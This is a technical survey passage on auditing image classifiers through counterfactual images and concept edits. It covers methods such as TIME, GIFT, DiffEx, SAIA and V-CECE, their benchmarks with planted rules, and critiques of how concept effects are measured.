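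Most methods for generating counterfactual images need the classifier's gradients, and Global Counterfactual Directions needs its scores. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels.

TIME relies on Stable Diffusion, which can draw images from written prompts. The model represents each word of a prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers. A user can teach it a new word by adjusting a new embedding until prompts that contain it reproduce a set of example images, while the rest of the model stays fixed. TIME has three steps:

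1. Learn a word for the dataset as a whole, using all the images and no labels.
2. Submit the images to the classifier and sort them by the label it returns. For each class, learn another word from the images with that label.
3. To edit a photograph labelled "young", run the diffusion model in reverse with the "young" prompt. This gives a partly noisy image from which the model could rebuild the photograph. Then remove the noise using the "old" prompt instead.

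At each stage of noise removal, TIME combines two estimates of the noise in the current image x:

```
(1 + w) · ε(x, "old" prompt)  −  w · ε(x, "young" prompt)
```

The first term moves the image towards those the classifier labels "old", and the second moves it away from those labelled "young". The number w sets the strength. If the label doesn't change, TIME repeats the edit with more noise or a larger w.

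TIME flipped 97.1% of decisions on smiling and 89.9% on age in CelebA-HQ, close to the rates of methods that use gradients. In a test on smiling, replacing the push away from the original class with the standard form of guidance lowered the flip rate from 92.9% to 75.9%.

However, TIME's edits are larger. On age, TIME changed an average of 4.2 facial attributes per image, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 for ACE. A face-recognition check matched only 79.3% of TIME's edited faces to the original person, compared with 99.6% of ACE's. Retrying makes this worse, because the settings that flip more labels also change more of the face. On driving scenes, TIME flipped 81.8% of decisions but altered almost the whole image. Jeanneret and colleagues still found some of these pairs informative, such as one in which the red traffic lights had disappeared, but a person has to notice that change among all the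 others.

The learned words stand in for the classifier, but they capture what images with each label tend to look like, not which of those features the classifier uses. Smaller edits would not solve this problem. Suppose again that the classifier responds only to grey hair. If people with grey hair wear glasses more often, the word for "old" will come to include glasses, and TIME will tend to add both. The glasses will then appear in pair after pair, so collecting more pairs won't expose the mistake. A method that follows the classifier's gradients is less likely to add glasses, because they don't affect the score, although its generator may still produce grey hair and glasses together.

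The stand-in can also miss features that decide the classification of only a few images, because they have little influence on a word learned from thousands. TIME doesn't use the classifier's scores, so a face that scores 0.51 for "old" counts as much as one that scores 0.99.

### From pairs to tested rules: GIFT

GIFT uses counterfactual pairs only to propose concepts, which it puts into words and then tests. As Zablocki and colleagues describe it in the first version of their paper, from November 2024, the procedure runs as follows:

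1. Produce a counterfactual for each of a set of images. They used about 100 pairs for simple scenes and 150 for driving scenes.
2. Have a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, list the differences within each pair.
3. Give all the lists to a language model, together with the direction in which each label changed, and ask for factors that recur. The prompt calls the classes only 0 and 1, so the model can't answer simply from general knowledge of what makes a face look old.
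4. Ask another vision-language model whether each proposed concept is present in each test image. Drop the concepts whose presence has little to do with the classifier's label.
5. For the remaining concepts, use an image editor to add the concept where it is absent and remove it where it is present. Record how the label changes.
6. Combine concepts and test the combinations in the same way.

Step 4 ranks concepts by a quantity called directed information:

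```
DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)
```

H(c) is the uncertainty about whether an image contains concept c, and I(c; y) is how much knowing the label y reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(c; y)/H(c) is 100% if the concept appears in every image of one class and in none of the other, and 0% if it is equally common in both.

This filter saves many edits, but it can discard a concept that matters. For the age classifier, the language model proposed 27 concepts, and Zablocki and colleagues report editing results for seven. "Thick eyebrow" had a directed information of 0.0% and was not among the seven, yet StylEx had ranked eyebrow thickness second for a different age classifier. The two classifiers may differ, but a correlation of zero doesn't show that thick eyebrows have no effect on this one. If thick eyebrows made the classifier more likely to label a face "young", but were most common on men,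 whom it more often labelled "old" for other reasons, the two tendencies could cancel out.

Step 5 estimates the causal concept effect. For each test image, GIFT subtracts the classifier's label for the version without the concept from its label for the version with it. It then averages these differences (over 200 images for the faces) and takes the absolute value. Dropping the sign is convenient when the class numbering is arbitrary, but an auditor should keep the sign because it shows whether adding glasses makes the classifier more or less likely to label a face "old". A revised version of the paper by Zablocki and colleagues also estimates the probability that a concept is both necessary and sufficient for the label.

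Zablocki and colleagues needed white-box access for the first step because the methods they used, ACE for faces and OCTET for the other images, both rely on the classifier's gradients. OCTET's generator represents a scene as separate objects, which it can move, insert or remove. The later steps need only labels, and the components are designed to be interchangeable, so an auditor could in principle use TIME for the first step and run the whole procedure with black-box access. The published experiments don't include that combination.

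### Twelve classifiers with planted rules

To test whether GIFT recovers the right rule, Zablocki and colleagues trained classifiers with planted rules, which researchers build in deliberately so that they know the right answer. The images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with up to ten simple objects on a plain background. The researchers trained two network designs on each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". All twelve classifiers were at least 96% accurate.

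After one pass, without combining concepts, the true rule had the largest causal concept effect for 11 of the 12. But the editing step did not change which rule came first in any of these 11. For two of them, the language model proposed only the true rule. For the other nine, ranking by directed information would have put the same rule first, probably because colour and material vary largely independently in these scenes. The two rankings did disagree on faces, where signs of age tend to occur together.

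The size of the effect also didn't reliably show whether a rule was correct. "Metal object", the exact rule for one classifier, scored 24%. "Small yellow rubber sphere" scored 58% on another classifier, though that classifier's actual rule covered yellow rubber objects of any size and shape. An auditor can use these scores to compare candidate rules for the same classifier, but no fixed threshold would separate correct rules from incorrect ones across classifiers.

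Describing the differences within each pair was essential. When Zablocki and colleagues instead captioned every image separately and gave the language model the captions sorted by label, it proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. Part of the drop may be due to the change of captioning model, because the original one was trained specifically on changes in CLEVR scenes. That training left it unable to describe changes of shape or size, so none of the planted rules involved either.

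A later method, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), explains a classifier without using image pairs. It adjusts text prompts until a diffusion model generates images that strongly activate the classifier, and uses a language model to write an explanation. This requires no photographs, but the generated images have no originals to compare them with.

### The red metal object

The one failure among the twelve was a classifier that looked for a red metal object. In its counterfactual pairs, a red metal ball had appeared, a red object had turned purple, or a red metal block had turned to rubber. The language model drew two rules from the descriptions, "red object" and "metal object". Each is half of the answer. Zablocki and colleagues then tried combining them:

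| Rule tested: class 1 contains a... | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|
| red object | 43% |
| metal object | 12% |
| red object or metal object | 17% |
| red metal object | 62% |

A partial rule can score well even with perfect edits, which helps explain how "red object" reached 43% without being the full rule. With 200 images, half in each class, and a classifier that follows its rule exactly, removing every red object would change the labels of all 100 images in class 1, because each contains a red metal object. In class 0, any red objects are rubber, so removing them would change nothing. Adding a red object to a class 0 image that has none would change the label only if the object were metal. "Red object" would therefore score at least 50%.

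By the same reasoning, "metal object" should score at least 50%, but it scored 12%, most likely because the scenes contained several metal objects and the editor failed to remove them all. Imperfect edits also help explain why the true rule reached only 62% (see the section on measurement). A score near 50% could therefore mean that the concept is only half of the rule, or that it is the full rule but the edits were poor. To find out which, the auditor has to try a narrower concept and see whether the score rises.

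Finding the right combination of concepts was easy here because two concepts allow few combinations. Zablocki and colleagues made the successful combination by hand, and they already knew the rule. Seven concepts give 21 pairs and 35 triples, and each combination needs its own set of edits. The researchers' first attempts to have a language model direct this search were unsatisfactory.

### Combinations on the age classifier

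The age classifier had no planted rule, so nobody knew the right answer. Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept, but combinations that included them did much better:

| Concepts edited | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 10.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 9.0% |
| Grey hair and wrinkles around the eyes | 7.8% |
| Receding hairline and forehead wrinkles | 8.2% |
| Glasses and wrinkles around the eyes | 21.7% |
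| Glasses and receding hairline | 24.6% |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and wrinkles around the eyes | 26.8% |

Glasses and a receding hairline together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, 17.0%. We would expect this if many faces need more than one sign of age before the label changes. But combining gained nothing for the pairs without glasses, so this can't be the full explanation. Glasses may influence the classifier more, or they may be easier for an image editor to draw convincingly than grey hair or a new hairline.

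Zablocki and colleagues take the low scores for single concepts as a good sign, because the scores suggest that the classifier doesn't depend too heavily on any one attribute. But scores would also be low if the edits didn't fully add or remove the concept. Scores near 10% call for some caution too. On a second CLEVR classifier, which detected red metal objects, "rubber object" scored 8.6%, though adding or removing rubber should make no difference to that rule. The faces involved a different classifier and different editing tools, so 8.6% isn't an estimate of the error there, but it is a reason to edit something irrelevant as a control before reporting that glasses matter.

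Even the best combination may have left up to 73% of the labels unchanged. The evidence supports the claim that glasses and wrinkles influence this classifier, but it is far from enough to determine the classifier's decision rule.

### The left-lane rule

The driving classifier from the start of this section also had a planted rule. OCTET's developers had trained it on images in which every scene with vehicles on the left was labelled "cannot turn right", as were the scenes where a right turn was actually impossible. The captions for these complicated scenes were long and sometimes described changes that weren't there. The language model needed at least 20 pairs to identify the planted rule reliably, whereas three had been enough on CLEVR.

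GIFT produced 13 candidate concepts, including wet roads, red traffic lights and a bright dashboard. Three had both a noticeable correlation with the label and a large effect:

| Concept | Directed information | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

The left lane was hard to get onto this list. When Zablocki and colleagues asked a language model to suggest possible biases from the class names alone, it gave only generic ones. Captioning each image separately didn't lead to the left lane either. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports that people who looked through the counterfactual pairs themselves found the planted rule 65% of the time.

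GIFT failed here by the standard used on CLEVR, where success meant ranking the true rule first. An auditor who didn't know the true rule would see "dense traffic" at the top, which is a good reason not to turn right, and might conclude that the classifier was working as intended. Ranking by directed information would instead have put traffic close to the car first, which sounds just as sensible.

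Zablocki and colleagues argue that the left-lane result should immediately catch the attention of anyone evaluating the classifier. It probably would, because most people know that a car in the left lane doesn't stop anyone turning right. But the scores don't provide that knowledge, and someone auditing a classifier of skin lesions might have no such intuition about which of three related features was out of place.

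The gap between 51% and 45% is also weak evidence that traffic in general matters more. If this test used 200 images, as the one on faces did, the gap is about 12 images. More importantly, the concepts overlap: filling a street with traffic usually puts vehicles in the left lane, so "dense traffic" could score highly even if the classifier ignored every other lane. A broad concept can outscore the true, narrower one when adding the broad concept to an image nearly always adds the narrow one too. This was not the case in the CLEVR test, where "yellow object" scored below "yellow rubber object", because a single added yellow object might be metal and so fail to satisfy the rule.

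The auditor needs an edit that tests whether the classifier used traffic in general or only traffic in the left lane, such as adding vehicles everywhere except the left lane. Most of the effect should remain if the classifier used traffic in general, and nearly all of it should vanish if it used only the left lane. Adding the same number of vehicles to the right lane alone would be a useful comparison, but the auditor would have to think of it, because the right lane was not among the 13 candidates.

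## Proposing concepts in words and testing them by editing images

GIFT compares counterfactual images before it puts any concept into words. An auditor can instead start by writing down a concept, such as "wears glasses", then make images with and without it and submit them to the classifier. Because the concept is already in words, nobody has to work out what a latent coordinate means. A general-purpose generator that follows written instructions can make the images, so the auditor needs no gradients and trains nothing. But the auditor does need a good source of concepts, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get them.

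### DiffEx: a tree of concepts

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, take their concepts from a vision-language model. They show it a few images of the kind the classifier handles and ask for a tree of visible features. In the tree for faces, "mouth features" divides into "beard" and "moustache", and "beard" divides into styles such as the goatee. Their method, DiffEx, adds one concept at a time to a set of N images and computes how far the classifier's average score moves:

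```
I(s) = | (1/N) · Σ C(edit(x_i, s))  −  (1/N) · Σ C(x_i) |
```

Here C is the classifier's score for the chosen class and s is the concept. Kazimi and colleagues use this formula in their CVPR 2025 version. Their earlier version averaged the size of the change in each image instead, which can rank concepts differently. The earlier formula detects effects that cancel out in the later one because the score rises in some images and falls in others. But it also counts every random fluctuation an edit causes, so even an irrelevant concept gets a positive value.

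Testing the whole tree would take too many edits, so DiffEx starts with the broadest branches, keeps the few with the largest effects and expands only those. It keeps a narrower concept only if it has a larger effect than its parent. This can miss an important concept. For example, Kazimi and colleagues found that hairbands made faces look younger to their age classifier and glasses made them look older. If both were in a branch called "accessories", the effect of the whole branch could be close to zero, and DiffEx would then drop it without testing glasses.

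DiffEx needs only the classifier's scores. Besides the effect of glasses, it found that adding a collar to an animal made a cat/dog classifier much more likely to output "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest this is because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training images.

Fifty people rated the edits from 1 to 5 on how well they left the rest of the image alone, and the average was only 3.2 for both birds and faces. In a second study, 35 people looked at edited images of birds and chose which of four attributes explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. But only the DiffEx images came with the name of the attribute, so the comparison is weak evidence that DiffEx's images are clearer.

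### SAIA: an agent that revises its hypotheses

DiffEx fixes its list of concepts before the classifier scores any images. An agent, here a language model that can run code and act on the results, can change the list as scores come in. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early agent called MAIA. It used the vision-language model GPT-4V to write short programs that generated and edited images, ran them through a network and returned the results.

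MAIA was used mainly to describe single hidden units, which requires white-box access, but it was also run on the output scores of an image classifier. It needed human supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. Its image editor often failed to remove objects, so MAIA was instructed to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie.

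Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test of the agent's own conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and a class such as "vase", and looks for features that raise or lower the score of images that do contain a vase. It has six tools:

- submit an image and read its score;
- retrieve the highest-scoring photographs from a fixed dataset;
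- generate an image from a written description;
- edit an existing image;
- summarise in words what several images show;
- save images, text and scores in a notebook for later steps.

A run proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists features that might matter, writes code to test them, reads the scores and revises the list. It repeats this until it reaches a conclusion, such as "prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
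2. A separate language model receives the conclusion and writes 20 image descriptions. All of them include a teddy bear. Ten include the educational setting and should score high if the conclusion is right. The other ten leave it out and should score low.
3. A generator draws the 20 images and the classifier scores them.
4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns the conclusion. Li and colleagues set this threshold by trial.
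5. Otherwise the agent receives the 20 images with their scores, along with ten high-scoring real photographs. It proposes new hypotheses and returns to step 1.
6. If no conclusion has passed after ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that best matched the classifier's scores.

In the teddy bear example, images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds. Each round took 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3. SAIA needs only the classifier's scores, but retrieving the highest-scoring photographs means submitting the whole dataset to the classifier. The classifier's owner may not allow this if they limit queries.

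The test in steps 2 to 4 compares two groups of unrelated images, not edited versions of the same image. If the generator tends to put a blackboard in every classroom, a classifier that responds to blackboards will pass the test for "classroom". The agent can use its editing tool to tell the two concepts apart, but the stopping rule doesn't require it to. An auditor should also ask for the final test scores, because SAIA returns a conclusion even when none of them pass.

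Li and colleagues tested how SAIA handles errors and bias in the image generator. They replaced half of SAIA's image descriptions with blank text, so that the generator drew something unrelated. In 80% of these cases, SAIA detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored the images. They also had SAIA examine a tie detector that favoured ties on men, with the generator biased towards drawing either men or women. SAIA found the rule every time, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. This makes sense, because a feature present in nearly every test image can't explain why some images score higher than others. Even the unmodified generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

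### A benchmark of 130 models

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted rules of 18 kinds: five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and four age and gender groups. They didn't train any of these models. Each one combines two existing networks. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, scores the target object, for instance a bench. A second network checks for the planted feature. About 70 of the models use SigLIP for this, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "a red bus". The other 60 use FairFace, which estimates the age and gender of the person in the image. The output for a bench detector is:

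```
a low random number      if there is no bench
O(image)                 if there is a bench and the planted feature
O(image) · (1 − α)       if there is a bench without the feature
```

O is Grounding DINO's score, and α sets how strongly the model depends on the feature. Li and colleagues write that they multiply the score by α, but also that a higher α means a stronger dependence. These statements contradict each other, and multiplying by 1 − α fits their results.

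The main measure is how well a conclusion predicts the model's scores on ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. On this measure, SAIA improved from round to round and finished ahead of three baselines: an agent like MAIA, the best of ten such agents, and a method that only describes high-scoring photographs. But SAIA uses almost the same test to decide when to stop, so its results should improve somewhat even if its conclusions get no closer to the planted rule.

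A second measure avoids this problem. GPT-4 compared two conclusions, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, with the planted rule and chose the closer one. When the dependence was strong (α = 0.9), it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline. This is a modest lead, since two equally good methods would each be chosen 50% of the time. A rate of 60% could arise if the two conclusions were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was better for the other 20%. This measure doesn't show how often SAIA found the planted rule, because both conclusions could be right or both wrong.

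Li and colleagues directly report the recovery of planted features only for ten extra models, each with two such features. Five of these models give their full score only when both features are present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, while the other five give it when either one is present.

| Rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
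| Both required | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either suffices | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Either suffices | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA thus recovered both features in four of the five "both required" models (80%) and one of the five "either suffices" models (20%), though with so few models, a single one changes the rate by 20 points. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the "either suffices" models because it stopped after finding one feature. That can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither feature in the other three. Their appendix describes a more likely cause. For the detector that accepted benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the conclusion partly predicts the scores without naming either feature. "Either suffices"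 rules are also harder to detect by editing, because removing one feature changes nothing while the other is present (see the section on measurement).

### Whether the benchmark favours concepts in words

This benchmark contains only the kind of rule that SAIA can express. Every SigLIP rule started as a phrase, so each has a short description in English. FairFace takes no written prompt, but age and gender are just as easy to name. A trained classifier may instead respond to a faint texture or a mixture of shapes that nobody has a word for.

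Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they tested MAIA on 85 artificial units made with a similar text-guided detector. They checked by hand that the detector could find every concept they used, and noted that such detectors can't imitate some units in real networks, like those that respond to edges. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of the artificial units to those of human experts 53% of the time, but that result covers only behaviour that can be named.

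SAIA has two further advantages here. First, it is instructed to consider settings and demographic groups, with "prefers white dogs" and "prefers surfboards on a beach" as sample answers, and the planted rules include white objects and beach settings. Second, the generator and SigLIP both learned from images paired with text, so SigLIP is likely to recognize a beach that the generator draws. SAIA would not have this second advantage with a classifier trained on a hospital's own scans.

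The design can also count against SAIA. The planted rule is whatever SigLIP responds to, which may differ from the phrase. If SigLIP matches any sandy ground to "beach", an agent that reports "sandy ground" has described the model correctly, but the judge may prefer a rival that wrote "beach".

The comparison between SAIA and its baselines still holds, since all of them answer in words. But the benchmark can't show whether SAIA would beat a method such as StylEx, which can find a visible change before anyone has named it. It also can't show how often SAIA would succeed on an ordinary trained classifier. A fairer benchmark would include classifiers trained to use something hard to name, and would reward a method for reporting that it found no adequate description.

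### SAIA on trained models

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. One was CLIP, which they used to score how well an image matches a caption such as "A picture of a scientist". The other was YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving. They then chose real photographs with and without each feature SAIA had reported and compared the average scores:

| Model and class | Feature SAIA reported | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
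|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The scores differed in the same direction each time, which Li and colleagues take as strong support for the findings. But the difference shrank by more than half for teachers and grew fivefold for cyclists, so its size in generated images is a poor estimate of its size in real ones. In the photographs, pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera and less hidden by parked cars, and either could raise the score. An auditor could check this by painting out the crosswalk and leaving the pedestrian unchanged.

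### V-CECE: a list of objects to change

SAIA gets its hypotheses from a language model, whereas *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gets them from a second image. It uses datasets in which annotators have listed the objects in every image. For a street scene that the classifier labels "stop", V-CECE finds a similar scene labelled "move" and calculates the smallest overall change that would turn the first scene's object list into the second's.

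The size of each edit is measured in WordNet, a database that links word meanings from the specific to the general. The size of a replacement is the length of the shortest path between the two objects' words, so replacing a car with a truck is a smaller edit than replacing it with a tree. The size of an addition or deletion is the length of the path from the object's word to the top of the database. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, then finds the set of additions, deletions and replacements with the smallest total size.

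V-CECE makes these edits one at a time. A detector marks the object, and Stable Diffusion repaints ("inpaints") the marked area and a small margin around it. The classifier labels the new image after each edit, and V-CECE stops when the label changes or no edits are left. Because V-CECE needs only the classifier's labels, it also works on commercial models that return nothing else.

Spanos and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the edits. In the "local" order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses the next edit based on the current image. The "global" order starts with the edits that appear most consistently in the lists for the whole dataset. The third order ranks the edits proposed for the particular image by their global scores.

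They used V-CECE on several trained networks and on Claude models, which they asked to label dashboard-camera images as "stop" or "move". In a separate study, 31 people looked at sequences of edited images, marked the step where they thought the label should change, and judged whether the images had severe visual defects. The first two columns of numbers below give the range over the three orders. The last three come from the images in the human study.

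| Classifier | Flip rate | Average edits | Study: edits before the classifier flipped | Study: edits people thought enough | Study: visually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.8–88.9% | 4.8–5.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 59.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.8–98.1% | 3.8–4.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1–95.6% | 3.1–3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6–98.1% | 2.4–3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81.2% |
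| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5–99.8% | 3.0–3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 96.4–98.2% | 3.8–4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70.0% |

About 40% of the DenseNet images had visible defects. The paper's table gives 59.7% as the share that were visually correct, but its text mistakenly gives that figure as the share that were incorrect. The appendix agrees with the table. It also puts DenseNet's correct share at around 60%, and its figures for the three orders (64.6%, 57.9% and 56.7%) average 59.7%.

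V-CECE flipped slightly more of DenseNet's decisions than TIME did, and an auditor can see which objects changed. But its images were less realistic than TIME's by the usual automatic measure.

### Whether the edit list must change the class

V-CECE stops editing an image only when the predicted class changes or the list of edits runs out. 11% to 15% of the DenseNet images kept their label after all the edits, which contradicts the statement by Spanos and colleagues that applying the whole list is guaranteed to change the class.

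The guarantee relies on the edited image containing the same objects as a real image from the other class, so it assumes that the classifier's output depends only on which objects are present. But the list of objects doesn't record where they are, and a car directly ahead is a reason to stop while one parked at the kerb is not. The inpainting can also fail, leaving part of the car or a smear in its place. The matching procedure guarantees only that the edits have the smallest total WordNet distance, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

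An auditor can still learn something when the edits don't change the label the classifier gives an image. Either the edits went wrong, which a person can often see, or the classifier uses something missing from the list of proposed concepts, such as an object's size or position.

### Whether convolutional networks ignore human concepts

In *V-CECE*, Spanos and colleagues make the broader claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's understanding of road scenes is compatible with that of humans and that convolutional networks' is not. DenseNet, a convolutional network (the traditional design for image classifiers), needed about three more edits than people thought necessary, while Claude needed about one more. In one example, the first edit removed a car that blocked the road. Claude then changed its label to "move", but DenseNet did so only after six edits, which had also removed part of the pavement and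 a building.

Their own figures don't support so general a conclusion. With the local order, V-CECE flipped 98.1% of the decisions made by EfficientNet, which is also a convolutional network, and a smaller share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On a second dataset, of everyday scenes, the convolutional network ResNet18 changed its label after 2.5 to 2.6 edits on average, compared with 2.7 to 3.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

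Spanos and colleagues also argue that the edits that changed the convolutional networks' predictions were inconsistent. They scored how consistently each concept appeared in the edits, and the highest score was 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 0.23 for DenseNet. However, the highest score for Claude 3 Haiku was also 0.23, and Haiku had more concepts with a nonzero score (39) than DenseNet (35). The most common edits that changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction from "stop" to "move" included removing poles and streetlights, which are not obvious reasons to stop a car.

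The human study also exaggerates the gap. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its label, so participants could choose that step or an earlier one, but not a later one. Anyone who thought the scene needed further edits could only answer "None of the above". The average for people therefore could not exceed the classifier's, and longer sequences allowed a larger gap.

The classifiers also had different tasks. The prompt for Claude explained that the label depended on whether the car had to stop or move given its surroundings, and included the instruction "Pay attention to the semantics that define each class." DenseNet learned only from its training images. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode raised the average number of edits from 3.0–3.5 to 3.8–4.4 without changing the network's weights, so an edit count evidently depends on more than how a network represents a scene.

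Finally, the inpainting may have caused some of DenseNet's delay. If DenseNet is sensitive to a smear where the car was, it may keep the label "stop" even though it responds to cars. An auditor could test this by repainting the same area with another car of similar size. If the score changes about as much as it does when the car is removed, the repainting caused the change.

On these driving scenes and with this editor, DenseNet often kept its label after an edit that most people thought should change it. This is useful to know about a driving classifier, but it doesn't show that DenseNet lacks human concepts, let alone that convolutional networks in general do.

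### Older editors and work from 2026

Newer image editors have since replaced the ones in these studies. V-CECE repainted scenes with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model; DiffEx used LEDITS++ with Stable Diffusion XL; and SAIA used InstructDiffusion. Better tools would probably help, though perhaps not in every case. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced MAIA's image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the stronger DALL-E 3, MAIA's descriptions got better at predicting what would activate units in two networks, with little change in a third.

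Work from 2026 builds on the same ideas for other purposes, so it doesn't show how much newer editors would change these results. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the MAIA agent to name concepts found inside a model in up to 25 rounds. *BiasEdit* (2026) detects and names an unwanted feature, then edits training images to break its link with the label. In one face dataset, it detects that "young" is associated with "woman", and an editor turns young women into young men. The aim is to train a fairer classifier, not to measure how much an existing one depends on gender.

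*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) is closer to an audit of classifiers made from diffusion models. It finds that they tend to be biased towards an object's typical attribute, such as its usual colour. The researchers checked every generated image by hand and discarded any that lacked the intended attribute. To test whether hidden traces of the generator caused the bias, they used the same process to draw objects in unnatural colours. The bias disappeared, but it should have remained if such traces had caused it. Users of SAIA or DiffEx could adopt both precautions, although checking every image by hand would make an automatic method slower.

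### The limit set by the proposer's vocabulary

Kazimi and colleagues note that DiffEx can find only concepts that its vision-language model has proposed, and that these proposals may miss features in specialised fields. Better image editors won't help find a concept that was never proposed. Skin pigmentation, which StylEx ranked first for its age classifier, does not appear among DiffEx's top ten for age. DiffEx examined a different age classifier, which may not use skin pigmentation. But an auditor can't tell from the ranking alone whether DiffEx tested skin pigmentation and found a small effect or never tested it. An auditor should therefore publish every concept tested, including those that had no effect.

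V-CECE has a narrower vocabulary, because it can change only objects that annotators have listed. It can delete a person but can't make the person look older. SAIA has the widest, since its agent can propose anything it can describe and sees the highest-scoring photographs before it settles on a hypothesis. Even so, expectations about what is plausible seem to affect what it finds. Half of the 60 models with planted age or gender rules had deliberately unlikely ones, such as favouring ties on women. SAIA's conclusions predicted these models' scores less well than those of models with stereotypical rules. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's own biases narrowed its hypotheses. This is a serious weakness in an auditing tool, because auditors most need help finding rules that nobody expects.

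Like StylEx's generator, the editor can only test concepts it can draw, and Li and colleagues warn that generated images are less reliable for rare concepts. A radiologist might suspect that a classifier responds to a particular pattern of fine lines in the lung, and describe it precisely, but a general-purpose editor may never have learned to draw it. StylEx's generator might reproduce the pattern if it had trained on such scans, but someone would still have to recognise it.

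## Measuring a concept's effect and checking the edit

An auditor who adds and removes glasses in many photographs might find a causal concept effect of 0.5. Several different decision rules would produce that number, and so would a larger effect measured with edits that often failed. A made-up case is useful because we can choose both the rule and the quality of the edits.

### One number, several rules

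Let A be "wears glasses" and B be "has grey hair". Each is present in half of the faces, and the two are independent, so a quarter of the faces have neither, a quarter have only glasses, a quarter have only grey hair and a quarter have both. The classifier outputs 1 for "old" and 0 for "young", and for now every edit succeeds. The effect of A is the average of its effect on faces with grey hair and its effect on faces without:

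```
effect of A = ½ · [f(A, B) − f(no A, B)] + ½ · [f(A, no B) − f(no A, no B)]

"A and B":                ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 0) = 0.5
"A or B":                 ½ · (1 − 1) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5
"exactly one of A, B":    ½ · (0 − 1) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0
```

Editing the glasses changes the label only on faces with grey hair under "A and B", and only on faces without it under "A or B". Each group is half of the faces, so the effect is 0.5 under both rules. Under "exactly one of A and B", editing the glasses changes every label, but half of the changes go in each direction, so they cancel in the average. The flip rate is still 100%, which is a good reason to report it next to the effect. This rule is a counterexample to the claim in Zablocki and colleagues' appendix that a concept with an effect close to zero has no impact on the decision. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so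 it doesn't prevent the cancellation.

To tell the rules apart, the auditor can make four versions of each face:

| Rule for "old" | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so the four outputs identify the rule. Comparing only "both" with "neither" can't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", because the effect is 1 under each. A score for editing two concepts together, like GIFT's 24.6% for glasses and a receding hairline, therefore can't show on its own whether the effect requires both concepts or either one is enough.

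The number of versions doubles with each concept, so seven concepts need 128 per face. But an auditor who has thought only of glasses can still find signs that another concept matters by sorting the edits by the original label. Under "A and B", removing glasses from "old" faces that wear them changes every label, while adding glasses to "young" faces without them changes half. Under "A or B", removal changes half of the labels and addition changes all of them. A gap between the two rates suggests that something besides glasses matters, though an editor that is better at removing glasses than at drawing them would also produce a gap.

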